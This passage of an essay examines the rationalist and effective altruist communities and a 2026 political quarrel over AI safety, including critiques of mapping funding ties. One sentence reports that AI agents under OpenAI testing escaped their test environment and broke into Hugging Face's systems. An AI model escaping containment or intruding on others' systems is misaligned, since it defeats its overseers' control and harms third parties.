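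In Alexander's theory, a tribe begins with people who are already alike in ways they may not be able to describe. They gather around a "rallying flag", usually a belief or an activity, and then develop their own jokes, heroes, customs and grievances. In his account, the rationalists already shared a taste for mathematics, programming and a certain style of thinking, and their flag was Yudkowsky's series of essays. People kept asking Alexander which belief made someone a rationalist, since many members did not expect a singularity and plenty of outsiders used Bayesian statistics. He answered that no such belief exists, and that communities "are best understood not logically but historically".

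This fits much of the evidence from the early years. It explains how a LessWrong user could be content with animal suffering and still belong, and why so many connections between the groups went through friends such as Amodei, Tomasik and Sinick. But Alexander also included "a set of shared philosophical assumptions like utilitarianism and reductionism" in the tribe's culture (reductionism is the view that we can explain complex things through their simpler parts). Only about six in ten LessWrong respondents even leaned towards consequentialism, the broader view that includes utilitarianism, so he seems to have overestimated how much his community agreed.

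If he is right that people defend an ideology partly to keep their friends, then a member who says that AI is the most important problem in the world may be expressing loyalty as well as a judgement. Surveys of beliefs can't easily separate the two. Loyalty may also lead a tribe that began with little agreement to agree more over time, as newcomers learn what their friends take for granted.

### The quarrel with the Trump administration

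Until 2026, these debates mainly interested insiders and a few academics. On 21 July that year, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

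The administration blamed effective altruism. The Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" over a picture of President Trump saluting. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) cites an Axios report that a memo circulating in the White House called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. The memo also accused effective altruists, some of whom work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described organisations tied to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

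Critics disagree about what the ideology is. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, wrote of a "far-left" machine. On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* called rationalism and longtermism the movement's "sister philosophies" and argued that its central premise gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing wealth, though it added that this was not true of everyone involved. Gebru and Torres had traced the same people's ideas to eugenics. A movement that critics describe as Marxist, plutocratic and eugenicist probably contains people with very different politics, although some of the critics may have misread it.

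Leaders of effective altruist organisations said that the movement has no single view. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health receives much more money. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if this means its story sometimes goes untold. An attendee at the October conference in New York said the movement was based on values that people could interpret differently.

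In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer replied that the administration was angry about the part of the movement concerned with extinction. Other members work on poverty or animals. He cited GiveWell's figures that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and that it expects these donations to save over 340,000 lives.

Robinson and Hoeijmakers run organisations under political attack, so they have strong reason to stress variety. The surveys still support them, since members' top priorities in 2024 were spread across AI, global health and animals. But their answer does not rebut the claim that some effective altruists coordinate on AI policy, because people who agree only that AI should slow down can still fund the same campaigns and time them together.

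Less hostile observers also treat the movement's aims as one. The Economist's leader, republished by Hindustan Times, called the accusation of fanaticism too crude and praised effective altruists for predicting AI's rapid progress. It reported that many of them consider it most urgent to stop AI from wiping out humanity, then summed up their moral calculus as "reducing suffering, impartially and everywhere". Tomasik and Bostrom had found these two goals to be in tension.

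### What a map of money and membership can prove

Student journalists at The Stanford Review made the most detailed case for a coordinated movement. Their article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examined Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, the two non-profits that had supported *Pacing the Frontier*. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had used the EA Forum since 2015 and spoken at EA Global in 2016. Hedley had also been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund. The other leader, Steven Adler, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through an intermediary. Encode AI took money from two funders that the students linked to Jaan Tallinn.

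Maps like this are useful for showing which organisations depend on a few donors and might close without them. They can also expose a campaign that hides its origins. The Dossier reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. If so, people who took Humans First for a spontaneous conservative movement had good reason to feel misled.

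A map of grants doesn't show whether funding shaped an organisation's beliefs, because a grant can come before or after agreement. If a foundation funds ten organisations that all want AI to slow down, they may have changed their position to get the money, or the foundation may have chosen them because they already held it. To tell which happened, an investigator has to compare what each organisation said before and after the grant. MIRI had been warning about AI for well over a decade when Open Philanthropy first funded it, and the funder publicly doubted the value of its research.

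If a map counts many kinds of tie, almost every organisation on it will have one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five people who work on AI policy has at some time posted on the EA Forum, spoken at a conference or held a job at an effective altruist organisation. If these people are spread at random, an organisation with ten staff has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of employing at least one of them. A tie is therefore weak evidence of a shared ideology until we know how often organisations on the other side of the argument have one.

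Treating such ties as evidence of membership can mislead, as Elon Musk's case shows. The students counted Hedley's 2016 talk at EA Global as a sign of membership. Musk spoke there in 2015 and was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, one of the two funders the students connected with Encode AI. By that standard, Musk would belong to the network, but in 2026 he helped spread The Dossier's attack on it.

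Dario Amodei would be near the centre of any such map. He once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela and works at Anthropic. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Amodei says he is not part of the movement. His denial doesn't settle the question, because the label has become a political liability. But anyone who wants to know what he believes can read his essays. He also runs a company whose work MIRI wants to stop, although the map would put him only a step or two from Yudkowsky.

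Some of the reported links to effective altruism are weak. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* tied a protest campaign called Irreplaceable to the movement because a strategist for the campaign also works at the Center for AI Safety and an announcement said the campaign originated there. Irreplaceable has not disclosed its donors. It launched with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and wants AI under public control. Many of its organisers may have reached their views through environmental politics without reading Bostrom.

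Evidence about recruitment is a better guide to belief than a chain of grants. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, a hostile article in a student magazine, describes organisers paid by the Centre for Effective Altruism to win over undergraduates. If that is accurate, the movement is deliberately spreading a set of ideas, but identifying them would require looking at what the students read and conclude. The article assumes that joining usually means giving to charities that guard against unlikely catastrophes, but by Robinson's account more of the movement's money goes to global health.

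### AI safety for other reasons

The administration, like Ahmed and colleagues, used "AI safety" for the work of people who fear an AI catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined a broader meaning, which they called the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They acknowledged that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were mainly about future catastrophes, but argued that the broader concept is better. It puts work on bias, misinformation and privacy in the same field as work on superintelligence, so that people can judge each project on its merits.

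This proposal about how to use a term doesn't change what the Singularity Institute was doing in 2005. In those years, nearly all the people who called themselves AI safety researchers or worked on Friendly AI were concerned with human extinction. By 2025 the field was large enough to include people who worked on reducing harms from AI without being concerned about extinction. For example, an engineer who checks whether a hiring program discriminates against women is reducing a harm caused by AI, but needs no opinion about extinction and may never have heard of LessWrong or effective altruism.

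Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left such people out. They treated "AI ethics", the study of harms that AI already causes, as a parallel community and did not examine it in depth. The AI safety community they described is therefore only part of AI safety on the Safety Conception.

Gebru also belongs to the field under this definition, because she proposes a way to reduce the harm that AI causes. She wants developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, since nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. She reached this position while rejecting nearly everything that Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped for.
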